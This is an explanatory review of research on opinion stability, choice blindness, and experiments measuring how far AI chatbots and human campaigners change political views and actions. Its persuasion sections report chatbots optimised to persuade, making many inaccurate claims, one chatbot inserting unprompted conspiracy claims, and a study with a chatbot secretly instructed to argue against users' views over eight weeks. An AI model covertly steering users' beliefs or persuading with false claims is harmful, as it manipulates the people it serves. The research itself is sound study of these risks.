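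On a question about whether government should leave electric power and housing to private business, people's answers four years apart agreed about as well as their answers two years apart. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have agreed less. Converse proposed that a minority had fixed opinions and that everyone else answered more or less at random, giving what he called "non-attitudes". If a share *s* of the public has fixed opinions and the rest flip coins, then the share who take the same side twice is *s* + (1 − *s*)/2. For that to equal 13 in 20, *s* must be 0.3, so seven people in ten would have no opinion on the question.

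Christopher Achen pointed out in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that the same figures would appear if everyone had a stable position but survey questions measured it badly. If the wording is vague or the answer categories don't fit, a person in the middle may tick "agree" one day and "disagree" the next. These errors would be as large after two years as after four, so agreement between interviews would be low but wouldn't decline. When Achen corrected for measurement error, most of the instability disappeared. He also found that the size of the error had little to do with people's education or interest in politics. That counts against Converse, who would expect well-informed people to answer much more reliably.

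Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder tested the idea more directly in *The Strength of Issues* (2008). If the errors are random, they should partly cancel when researchers average many questions on one subject, such as the government's role in the economy. Each answer contains the same underlying position plus a different error. Suppose that answers to a single question correlate at *r* between two interviews, and that the person's position hasn't changed. The average of *k* equally good questions should then correlate at

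*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

With *r* = 0.4, five questions give a correlation of 0.77, ten give 0.87 and twenty give 0.93. Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder found a similar steady rise. When measured with enough questions, people's positions on broad issues were almost as stable as their attachment to a party, and predicted their votes almost as well.

But averaging would also make the public Converse described look stable. Suppose that 30 per cent of people have firm views, split evenly between two sides, and answer all ten questions in line with their side. Everyone else flips a coin for each question. The coin-flippers' averages are mostly close to the middle, so most of the variation comes from the firm minority. The correlation between interviews then rises from 0.3 for a single question to 0.81 for the ten-question average. So a stable average doesn't show how many people have opinions.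 Better evidence for Achen's view is that errors were of similar size among people whose errors should have differed if Converse were right.

Averaging can't remove an error that everyone shares. If the word "forbid" makes all respondents more lenient, adding respondents or more questions that use the same word won't help. Averaging also produces a position on a broad subject, whereas most decisions are about particular options. A member of a housing cooperative may have a stable view on how much to spend on the building and still waver between re-tiling the roof and patching it.

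John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) offers an explanation for the wavering. In Zaller's model, people hold a mixture of considerations about a subject, many of them in conflict, and answer an interviewer's question from the few that come to mind. Suppose a woman has ten considerations about trade unions, six favourable and four unfavourable, and three come to mind at random. She will answer favourably two times in three, and will take the same side in two separate interviews only 56 per cent of the time, even though her considerations have not changed.

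Now suppose that the previous question was about strikes, so that one unfavourable consideration is sure to be among the three. The chance of a favourable answer drops from 67 to 42 per cent. This explains how wording and question order can change answers without changing anyone's beliefs, and why averaging works, since many questions draw out more of the mixture of considerations. Zaller and Achen can agree about most of the data. They disagree about what the average represents, because Zaller doesn't think each answer is a poor measure of a single true opinion.

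### Defending a choice you didn't make

If people know what they prefer, they should notice when someone hands them something they didn't choose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter held up photographs of two women, and the participant pointed to the one he found more attractive. The experimenter then laid the cards face down and slid one across the table. Behind each photograph was a hidden card showing the other woman, so on some rounds the experimenter could give the participant the face he had just rejected and ask him why he chose it.

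Johansson and colleagues asked 120 people to choose a face from each of 15 pairs, then asked them to explain their choices. In three of the pairs, the experimenter swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent even counting every suspicion they voiced afterwards. They were no better at noticing when the faces were less alike. Many explained their choice by features that only the rejected face had. One man, for example, picked a blonde woman and then praised her dark hair. Johansson and colleagues named this choice blindness. Researchers have since found it with jam, tea and financial decisions, and among people who label training data for AI models.

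Researchers then turned to subjects that matter more to people than strangers' faces. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, reversed two of the moral statements that 160 people had just rated, and 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal as their own view. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, used a similar method with voters in the last weeks of Sweden's 2010 election campaign. Each participant marked her voting intention on a scale from certain left to certain right, then rated 12 policies that divided the two coalitions, such as a higher petrol tax. While she did this, the experimenter secretly filled in a copy of the form with answers favouring the other side. When she handed back her form, he stuck the false answers over hers. He asked her to explain some of them, added up which coalition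 they favoured, and asked for her voting intention again.

The 113 people in this group corrected 22 per cent of the altered answers they had to explain, usually saying that they must have misread the question. Even so, 92 per cent of them accepted a total that put them in the wrong camp. Their voting intentions moved by 16 points on the 100-point scale towards the false total, compared with 2 points in a control group whose answers were not altered.

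Hall and colleagues concluded that up to 48 per cent of voters were open to changing sides, compared with about 10 per cent in polls. That estimate is too high because it includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after the experiment. Only 10 per cent switched from one coalition to the other, while 19 per cent went from a side to undecided and 6 per cent from undecided to a side. The same experimenter also gave the false total and asked the second question minutes later, and nobody checked how people voted.

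Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) later tested whether the changes last in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In two experiments, 372 people rated political proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Half the participants only read out their recorded answers, and the other half also gave reasons for them. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after a week.

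When people accepted a false answer, their attitudes moved about 20 points towards it if they had only read it out, and about 30 points if they had defended it. After a week, about 10 and 20 points of these shifts remained, respectively. Between 41 and 47 per cent of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side of the scale, compared with 12 to 17 per cent of unaltered answers. Inventing reasons for a view apparently helped people persuade themselves of it.

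These figures overstate the trick's effect on a typical person, because people who accepted a false answer had been less confident in their original one. Since the tablet chose at random which answers to alter, it is fairer to compare all the altered answers, including the corrected ones, with all the unaltered ones. That comparison gives a shift of about 12 points at first and between 5 and 7 a week later. Part of the lasting shift may also have come from people misremembering their original answers. *Self-delivered misinformation* found that people later misreported their original answer 70 per cent of the time when they had accepted an altered one, compared with 19 per cent when the answer had not been altered.

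An experiment in Argentina provides the most important qualification to the Swedish results. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) repeated Hall's experiment in Buenos Aires just before the 2015 presidential election. The 56 participants noticed only 40 per cent of the altered answers, but none of those who had named a candidate switched to another. Some said they could never bring themselves to vote for the other party, and others said the questions had left out what mattered to them.

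A further 3,106 people completed an online version, and 55 per cent of the alterations went unnoticed. A program then told the participants that a complex algorithm had placed them closer to the candidate they opposed. Of those with altered answers, 5 per cent changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9 per cent of the control group. This difference could easily be due to chance, and even allowing for a generous margin of error, the effect would be no more than about three percentage points.

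Participants also seemed to sense the alterations. They reported an average confidence of 74 out of 100 in altered answers they let stand, compared with 80 for similar answers they had really given. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. The lower confidence suggests that people can fail to object to a false answer without believing it.

Some of the contrast with Sweden may come from the method. The Argentine participants named a candidate instead of marking a scale, so small shifts towards the other side would not show. The online version also moved answers only just past the midpoint, and people feel less need to explain themselves to a screen than to an experimenter. But a result from the United States also suggests that loyalties are harder to shift than single answers. In *Depolarizing American voters* (Strandberg, Olson and colleagues, 2020), 122 people in New York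 rated Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, and experimenters secretly made some people's answers more moderate. Those people corrected only 12 per cent of the alterations they had to explain, and 94 per cent justified an overall score that made them look open-minded. Yet when they rated how competent each candidate was, their ratings were as far apart as the control group's.

### The same dilemma ten times

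Answers also change when nobody interferes. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens with moral choices in *Moral Change or Noise?*, a paper for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They saw eight facts about each patient, including how many years of life the patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how long they had waited.

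Each session had 60 such pairs, and participants took part in up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session. The order of the facts and the positions of the patients varied, which made the repeats hard to recognise. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions, so they judged each repeated pair six to ten times.

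On average, participants departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when nearly all the facts favoured one patient, and less consistent when the facts conflicted. A rate of 20 per cent is more inconsistent than it looks, because even someone who flipped a coin every time would depart from their usual answer only about 35 per cent of the time, since the usual answer is by definition the more frequent one. If someone departs from their usual answer 20 per cent of the time, any two of their answers to the same question will differ about a third of the time.

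Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to estimate how much weight they gave each fact. The models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were. Some participants relied more and more on a single fact, while others kept shifting the weights. A participant who settles on one fact may have worked out what she cares about, or she may just be tired, and we can't tell which from her choices alone. The difference matters for anyone who uses such answers to train an AI model, and for whether a preference formed during the sessions should count at all.

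### Whose answers last

Strength of opinion is the most consistent predictor of stability. In the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues, people's average confidence was 70 to 77 out of 100 in the answers they later corrected, and 56 to 58 in those they did not. In Argentina, people who had agreed or disagreed strongly with a statement were much more likely to notice an alteration. Part of this is an artefact, because moving an extreme answer across the midpoint is a bigger change and easier to notice. Even so, in the moral survey by Hall and colleagues, people missed 31 per cent of the reversals when their original answer was at the very end of the scale.

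Hall and colleagues found that Swedish voters who called themselves politically engaged, or certain of their views, missed as many altered answers as anyone else. Noticing a change seems to depend on whether the particular question matters to the person. Supporters of the Argentine government were best at spotting changes to their answers on welfare and the distribution of wealth, and its opponents on corruption. In *Attitude Importance and Attitude Change* (1988), Jon Krosnick found a similar pattern in ordinary surveys. Americans who called an issue personally important changed their position on it less during the 1980 election campaign.

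Attachment to a party is more durable than almost any opinion on an issue. It was the most stable answer in Converse's interviews, and Strandberg and colleagues cite work by David Sears and Carolyn Funk that found it largely unchanged over almost four decades. Sears and Funk's participants had been picked as children for their high intelligence scores, so they may have been steadier than most people. Party attachment also seems to have protected many votes in the choice-blindness experiments. About half of the Swedes who ignored the false total said they did so because of their ideology or past votes. Many of them had just defended answers they hadn't given, but they could keep their vote without having a stable opinion on issues like petrol tax.

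## How far can a deliberate persuader move people in an experiment?

The choice-blindness researchers changed people's answers with a trick, but most persuaders have to argue. Chatbots have made it much easier to measure how well arguing works, because one program can argue with thousands of people under the same instructions.

In the standard experiment, participants exchange typed messages about a policy with a persuader for about ten minutes, while a control group chats about something neutral or has no conversation. Everyone rates the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. People's opinions of a policy differ far more than a conversation usually changes them, so researchers can estimate the persuader's effect more precisely by comparing people who gave the same first rating.

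### Nineteen models and 707 positions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments of this kind with 76,977 people in the UK. They told 19 large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, to each argue for one of 707 political positions. The conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. Conversation itself seems to have helped, since a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points, and talking to the same model moved them about three points more.

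The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues report these gains, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Change | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training (projected) | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| A reward model that picks each reply (open models only) | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

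The reward model in the second row learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the other person's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, possibly because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter. Training a model to imitate the most persuasive past conversations made no clear difference.

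Telling the model to use facts was more persuasive than seven alternative instructions. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two well-known techniques from research on human persuasion, were less effective than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. No way of using information about the person, such as their age, party and original reasons for their opinion, increased the effect by more than a point.

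Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with the best combination of all these features would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. It would also make many more false statements. The average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16 per cent were inaccurate, or about one per conversation. Under the most persuasive conditions, there were 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, or six or seven.

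### Trump, Harris and psychedelic drugs

Opinions of well-known politicians moved less. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran around several elections. For the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbot was more persuasive when it discussed policies than when it discussed the candidate's personality, and it moved opponents more than supporters. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020.

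The effects were larger before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. They reached double digits in Massachusetts, where voters were deciding whether to legalise psychedelic drugs. This pattern makes sense if attachment to a party makes opinions harder to change, as it seemed to in the choice-blindness experiments. Most Americans had a settled view of Trump, but presumably few had one about psychedelics.

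These voters knew the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). The researchers told the chatbots to stick to facts, and most of what the chatbots said was accurate. But in all three countries, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones.

### AI against champion debaters

To judge whether a chatbot's 10-point effect is large, we need to know how far a skilled person could move people in the same conversation. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, randomly matched each participant with a human persuader or an AI model, without telling them which. In the experiments on attitudes, each conversation was about one of ten British policies and typically lasted 14 minutes.

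The human persuaders ranged from ordinary people to world-champion debaters. In one group, 1,154 people competed in a three-week persuasion tournament, and 87 of the best went on to face the AI. Another group was made up of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

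| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | The AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople chosen at random | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with between 24 and 34 per cent after talking to a person. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect separately, and even the most persuasive human, a coached debater, was 4 points behind the AI.

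The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and could look up what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only about a point, which could be due to chance.

The human debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited the length and speed of its messages. A debater's message averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, whereas the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to about 50 words every 92 seconds, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero.

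The contest favored the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, and the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or start writing before the other person had replied. They were also talking to strangers. A friend, a doctor or a canvasser on a doorstep might do better.

### Facts, tailoring and arguing back

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more factual claims into a conversation. Slowing it down cut the number from about 37 to 12. Participants then rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89 per cent of the differences in persuasiveness. Similarly, in the 2025 experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

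But the slowed AI and the coached debaters don't fit this account very well. Coaching added 1.6 claims per conversation, a 54 per cent increase, so the debaters still made only four or five. The slowed AI made 12 and persuaded people no better. The debaters either chose their claims better or did something else that worked. Besides changing the number of facts, slowing the AI down made participants enjoy the conversations less and find the AI more like a human.

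Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found stronger evidence against the account. In an experiment with newer models, they reused word for word the instruction that had worked best in 2025, which told the model to rely on facts. Overall, it made no clear difference. GPT-4.1 became less persuasive, raising the share of people on its side by 12.7 percentage points with the instruction and 17.1 without it. Claude Sonnet 4 was about equally persuasive either way. Perhaps some newer models already use plenty of facts without being told to. That would explain why the instruction stopped helping, but not why it made GPT-4.1 less persuasive.

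The models in that experiment were still very persuasive. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, they raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a 30-to-60-second video of a human advocate. These figures are changes in the share of people who agree, whereas Hackenburg's experiments measured points on a rating scale. A conversation takes longer than the video, which may account for some of the AI's advantage.

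Another possible explanation is that a chatbot can fit its arguments to each person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two American experiments with about 1,800 people each, one on immigration and one on what schools teach. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing opinion by writing a single general message, writing a message tailored to the person's background and views, arguing with them over six turns, or interviewing them about their own doubts. Nearly all of these shifted opinions, by about 2.5 to 4 points. Neither the tailored message nor the conversations did better than the general message, though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

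That result matches what Hackenburg and colleagues found about tailoring but not about conversation, which they found much more effective than a written message. The American conversations were short and used an older model, which may explain the difference. Some evidence does favour tailoring. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human opponent, but clearly more persuasive once it had a little personal information about the other person. However, any good conversation adapts to what people say, so the experiments measure only how much a profile adds to that, which seems to be very little.

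People may also behave differently towards a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated matters of taste, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but Tomaino and his co-author told some participants they were talking to a chatbot and others they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. They apparently saw little point in arguing with something that could not be persuaded.

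This can't fully explain why the AI beat the debaters, because nobody told those participants what they were talking to, though many may have guessed when a 300-word reply appeared in under a second. The slowed AI seemed more human, so people may have argued with it more, which would also have made it less persuasive. The experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the AI having fewer facts.

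### Warnings and wavering

If people yield to a chatbot partly because they don't argue with it, giving them a reason to argue should make them harder to persuade. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this by having ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of an economic belief that most economists reject, such as that trade deficits make a country poorer. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources biased towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from that party.

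Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, which was designed to provoke partisans, it still fell by 0.86, or 28 per cent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34 to 22 per cent. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, as Tomaino's explanation would predict.

In this experiment ChatGPT was correcting mistakes, so warning people that it was biased made them less likely to accept what most economists believe. A false warning would presumably reduce persuasion as much as a true one. Warnings can make people harder to persuade without making them better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

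Chatbots also seem better at creating doubt than conviction. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 talked to 1,968 people about issues such as housing and immigration, with instructions to either strengthen or weaken their views. It made people less confident in their opinions, for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that it could make them more confident. One reason may be that people who are already fairly sure have little room to become surer. People whose confidence has dropped may still be easier to move later, since the choice-blindness experiments suggested that people hold on best to opinions they are confident about.

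### Ten months later

About a month after the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained. In the election experiments, about a third remained. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again 5 to 10 months after the contests between humans and AI. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

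So about a seventh of the AI's effect remained, though the margin of error runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points. This is strong evidence that such conversations don't permanently rewrite people's opinions. Because some of the effect lasted, it's also unlikely that participants were only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since they would have little reason to keep that up for most of a year. A small lasting change could still be important if people talk to chatbots every week and the effects add up, but we can't learn from a single conversation whether they do.

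The effect of persuasion on a vote depends heavily on how soon the vote follows. A campaign that reached people the day before an election would need its effect to last only one night. If a housing cooperative debated its roof in spring and voted in autumn, most of the effect would have disappeared by the time of the vote.

### Getting people to act

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so Hackenburg and his co-authors also measured what people did. In the last of the 2026 contests, the AI competed against 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months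 later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what people gave.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to consider one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address and agree to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

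The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Of the eight strategies in the second experiment, arguing from facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition but the worst at getting people to sign it, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people plan exactly when and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

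Hackenburg and colleagues report no correlation between the effects on opinions and the effects on signing, and they warn that studies of opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. Their estimate of 0.18 is weak evidence because it rests on only eight strategies, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. A more convincing result is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

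The chatbot got those supporters to record a preference they already had, much as an organ-donation default does. A petition counts only the people who sign, so a side with a persuasive chatbot can look more popular even if nobody has changed their mind. The same could happen in any vote with low turnout.

### Learning or manipulation?

Changing someone's mind with facts seems like the opposite of manipulation, because people can check a factual claim and reject it. For example, someone who changes her mind about a policy when she first hears what it costs has learned something.

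It is less clear that anyone can inspect 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation, which leaves less than half a minute for each, including the time spent typing replies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when a persuader was getting things wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

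We don't yet know why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little weight, and a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Both could count as learning if the claims are true. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong without weighing any of them, and a persuader who relies on this is exploiting their judgment rather than informing it.

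The answer is clearer for the listener when the claims are false. If the beams weren't rotten, the builder has deceived Ines, and it makes no difference to her whether he lied or repeated something he hadn't checked. Many of the chatbots' false claims were probably unchecked rather than lies, since the models in the election experiments made errors even when told to be truthful. But anyone who deploys a chatbot with the most persuasive settings, knowing that three claims in ten will be wrong, is at least reckless with other people's beliefs.

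The chatbots' persuasiveness does not seem to depend on lying. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that inaccurate claims added no persuasive effect once they controlled for the total number of claims. The errors look like a by-product of making as many claims as possible. If so, a more accurate model might be just as persuasive, and its influence would be easier to defend.

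David Rand, a senior author of both the 2025 study of persuasive models and the election experiments, said in remarks printed by The Good Men Project that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission." In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, chatbots argued for raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour with people who opposed the increase, and against it with people who supported it. They persuaded people in both directions.

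People on each side may have learned something, since few of us know the best evidence against our own position. But people who hear only one side's case tend to move towards that side, however good the other case is. If a single campaign had controlled the chatbot, it would have chosen which side's evidence everyone heard.

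## How much does influence change opinions in ordinary life?

Researchers paid most of the people in those experiments to talk politics with a chatbot. In ordinary life, people ask chatbots for recipes and help with spreadsheets, and they are likely to notice if the answers keep turning to politics. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began putting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to influence its users without being noticed would have to do it more gradually. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much a gradual approach would change people's opinions.

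### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez and colleagues built a chatbot with the usual features and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. For the first four weeks, the chatbot had no hidden instruction about the issue the researchers planned to test. They paid people to use it to plan trips, check political claims and look up economic data, so that people would get used to it and trust it.

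They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The other two groups kept the ordinary version. In the final survey, one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

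The chatbot had a hidden instruction to watch for conversations that touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could then add a sentence or two making its case, at most once per conversation. This falls somewhere between persuasion and manipulation, because users could inspect the arguments but did not know that someone had instructed the chatbot to make them.

After five weeks, just a third of the group with the slanted chatbot had had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested economic topics to everyone's version of the site, but the share still reached only 60 per cent by the end. They estimate that reaching as many people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

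After eight weeks, this group's attitudes had moved 0.034 standard deviations towards the chatbot's side (95 per cent confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069). Support for a payment of $1,500 a month had moved by 1 percentage point (interval from −1.6 to 3.7). By comparison, the single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and support for the payment by 21 points.

### Why one conversation did ten times as much

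The slanted chatbot often had no chance to argue, and only about half the group had a conversation in which it clearly took its intended side. If it had no effect on the rest, its effect on the others was 0.034 divided by 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so the small number of clearly slanted conversations doesn't fully explain why its effect was smaller.

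The arguments were also very short. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a conversation about something else, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The arguments were often half-hearted too, since the chatbot tended to acknowledge the benefits of basic income before arguing against it.

Timing accounts for some of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, whereas a user of the slanted chatbot might last have read about basic income weeks before the survey. Among people who had a conversation with a suitable opening in the 24 hours before the survey, the effect of the slanted chatbot was 0.10 standard deviations. These people may differ from other users, so this is only suggestive. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but dropped it, so we don't know how much of the open conversation's effect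 lasted. If 40 per cent of it had lasted a month, as in the earlier experiments with GPT-4o, the remaining effect would have been 0.14 standard deviations, four times the overall effect of the slanted chatbot.

A hidden slant can work quite well when the conversation is about the subject in question, so secrecy does not seem to have been the problem. During the first four weeks, the same researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The effect was 0.10 three weeks later, and after nine weeks it was too small to distinguish from zero.

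Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely than the control group to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage companies from trying harder to persuade users. But willingness to keep using it fell by only 0.14 points on a five-point scale, and people used the chatbot just as much during the eight weeks. A company with a strong interest in some policy might accept a loss that small.

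The choice of issue probably made the effect larger than it normally would be. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, politicians on the left and right have supported similar ideas, and the subject fits naturally into conversations about work and money. Abortion came up in only 0.04 per cent of conversations on the site and immigration in 0.3 per cent, compared with 4.5 per cent for everyday questions about money and work. The researchers also paid users $4 for every week in which they had at least ten conversations, which probably gave the chatbot more opportunities than usual.

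The effect may also have been smaller because the researchers told participants that they might encounter persuasive material, and because they used ordinary models rather than models trained to persuade. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people invited took part, so the result may not hold for people less willing to try a researcher's chatbot.

### Letters, phone calls and visits

Election campaigns have the same trouble reaching people who have other things to do. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, collected 40 field experiments on letters, phone calls, home visits and advertisements in American elections, and ran nine more of their own. This table gives the average effects in the earlier experiments, mostly on the people whom the campaigns actually reached:

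| Election and timing | Effect in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General election, contact in the last two months | 0.13 | −0.29 to 0.55 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured at once | 2.13 | −0.20 to 4.45 |
| General election, earlier contact, measured later | −0.59 | −2.52 to 1.35 |
| Party primaries | 4.51 | −1.40 to 10.42 |
| Ballot measures | 3.23 | 1.44 to 5.03 |

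Kalla and Broockman estimate that a campaign persuades about one in 800 of the people it contacts close to a general election. In their own experiments on home visits in 2015 and 2016, the average effect was zero. Earlier contact sometimes has a temporary effect. In one experiment, television advertising raised a candidate's support by 5.4 points at first, but a later survey found no sign of the increase.

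Kalla and Broockman think this is because most voters in a general election can follow their party, and by the last weeks they have already heard what they want to know from the news. Ballot measures have no party label to follow. The chatbot experiments similarly found much larger effects on views on legalising psychedelic drugs than on support for Trump or Harris. The table also shows a clear effect for ballot measures, but the estimate for primaries is too uncertain to rule out zero.

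Opponents' efforts to win voters back can't explain these results, because opponents don't know which voters the experimenters picked and so can't target them alone. However, the experiments only measure the effect of adding a letter or a visit to everything else voters see and hear. A candidate might still gain or lose many votes by changing a policy or getting better news coverage.

Deep canvassing is the best-known exception to these disappointing results. The canvasser asks what the voter thinks, listens without judging, and swaps personal stories with them instead of reciting arguments. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes in South Florida reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

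Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, tested whether canvassers need stories to change voters' attitudes. Canvassers in Tennessee and California talked to some voters about unauthorised immigrants using both stories and arguments, and to others using arguments alone. In surveys taken up to about four months later, the conversations with stories had shifted attitudes in favour of immigrants by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, while arguments alone had no detectable effect. Voters assigned to the conversations with stories strongly supported an average of 33 per cent of the pro-immigrant policies, compared with 29 per cent in the control group.

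The full conversations averaged 11 minutes and the shorter ones 5, so the extra time may have helped, but Kalla and Broockman found no sign in a later experiment that longer conversations worked better. The chatbot results are harder to explain, because telling a chatbot to use facts was more effective than telling it to use deep canvassing. Perhaps facts work on people who have agreed to listen, while a stranger at the door must first overcome their reluctance to be told they are wrong. Text on a screen may also be a poor substitute for a sympathetic listener.

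### What people see on social media

A social media company can do more than add one message, because it controls which posts appear in each user's feed. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on experiments involving users who had agreed to take part.

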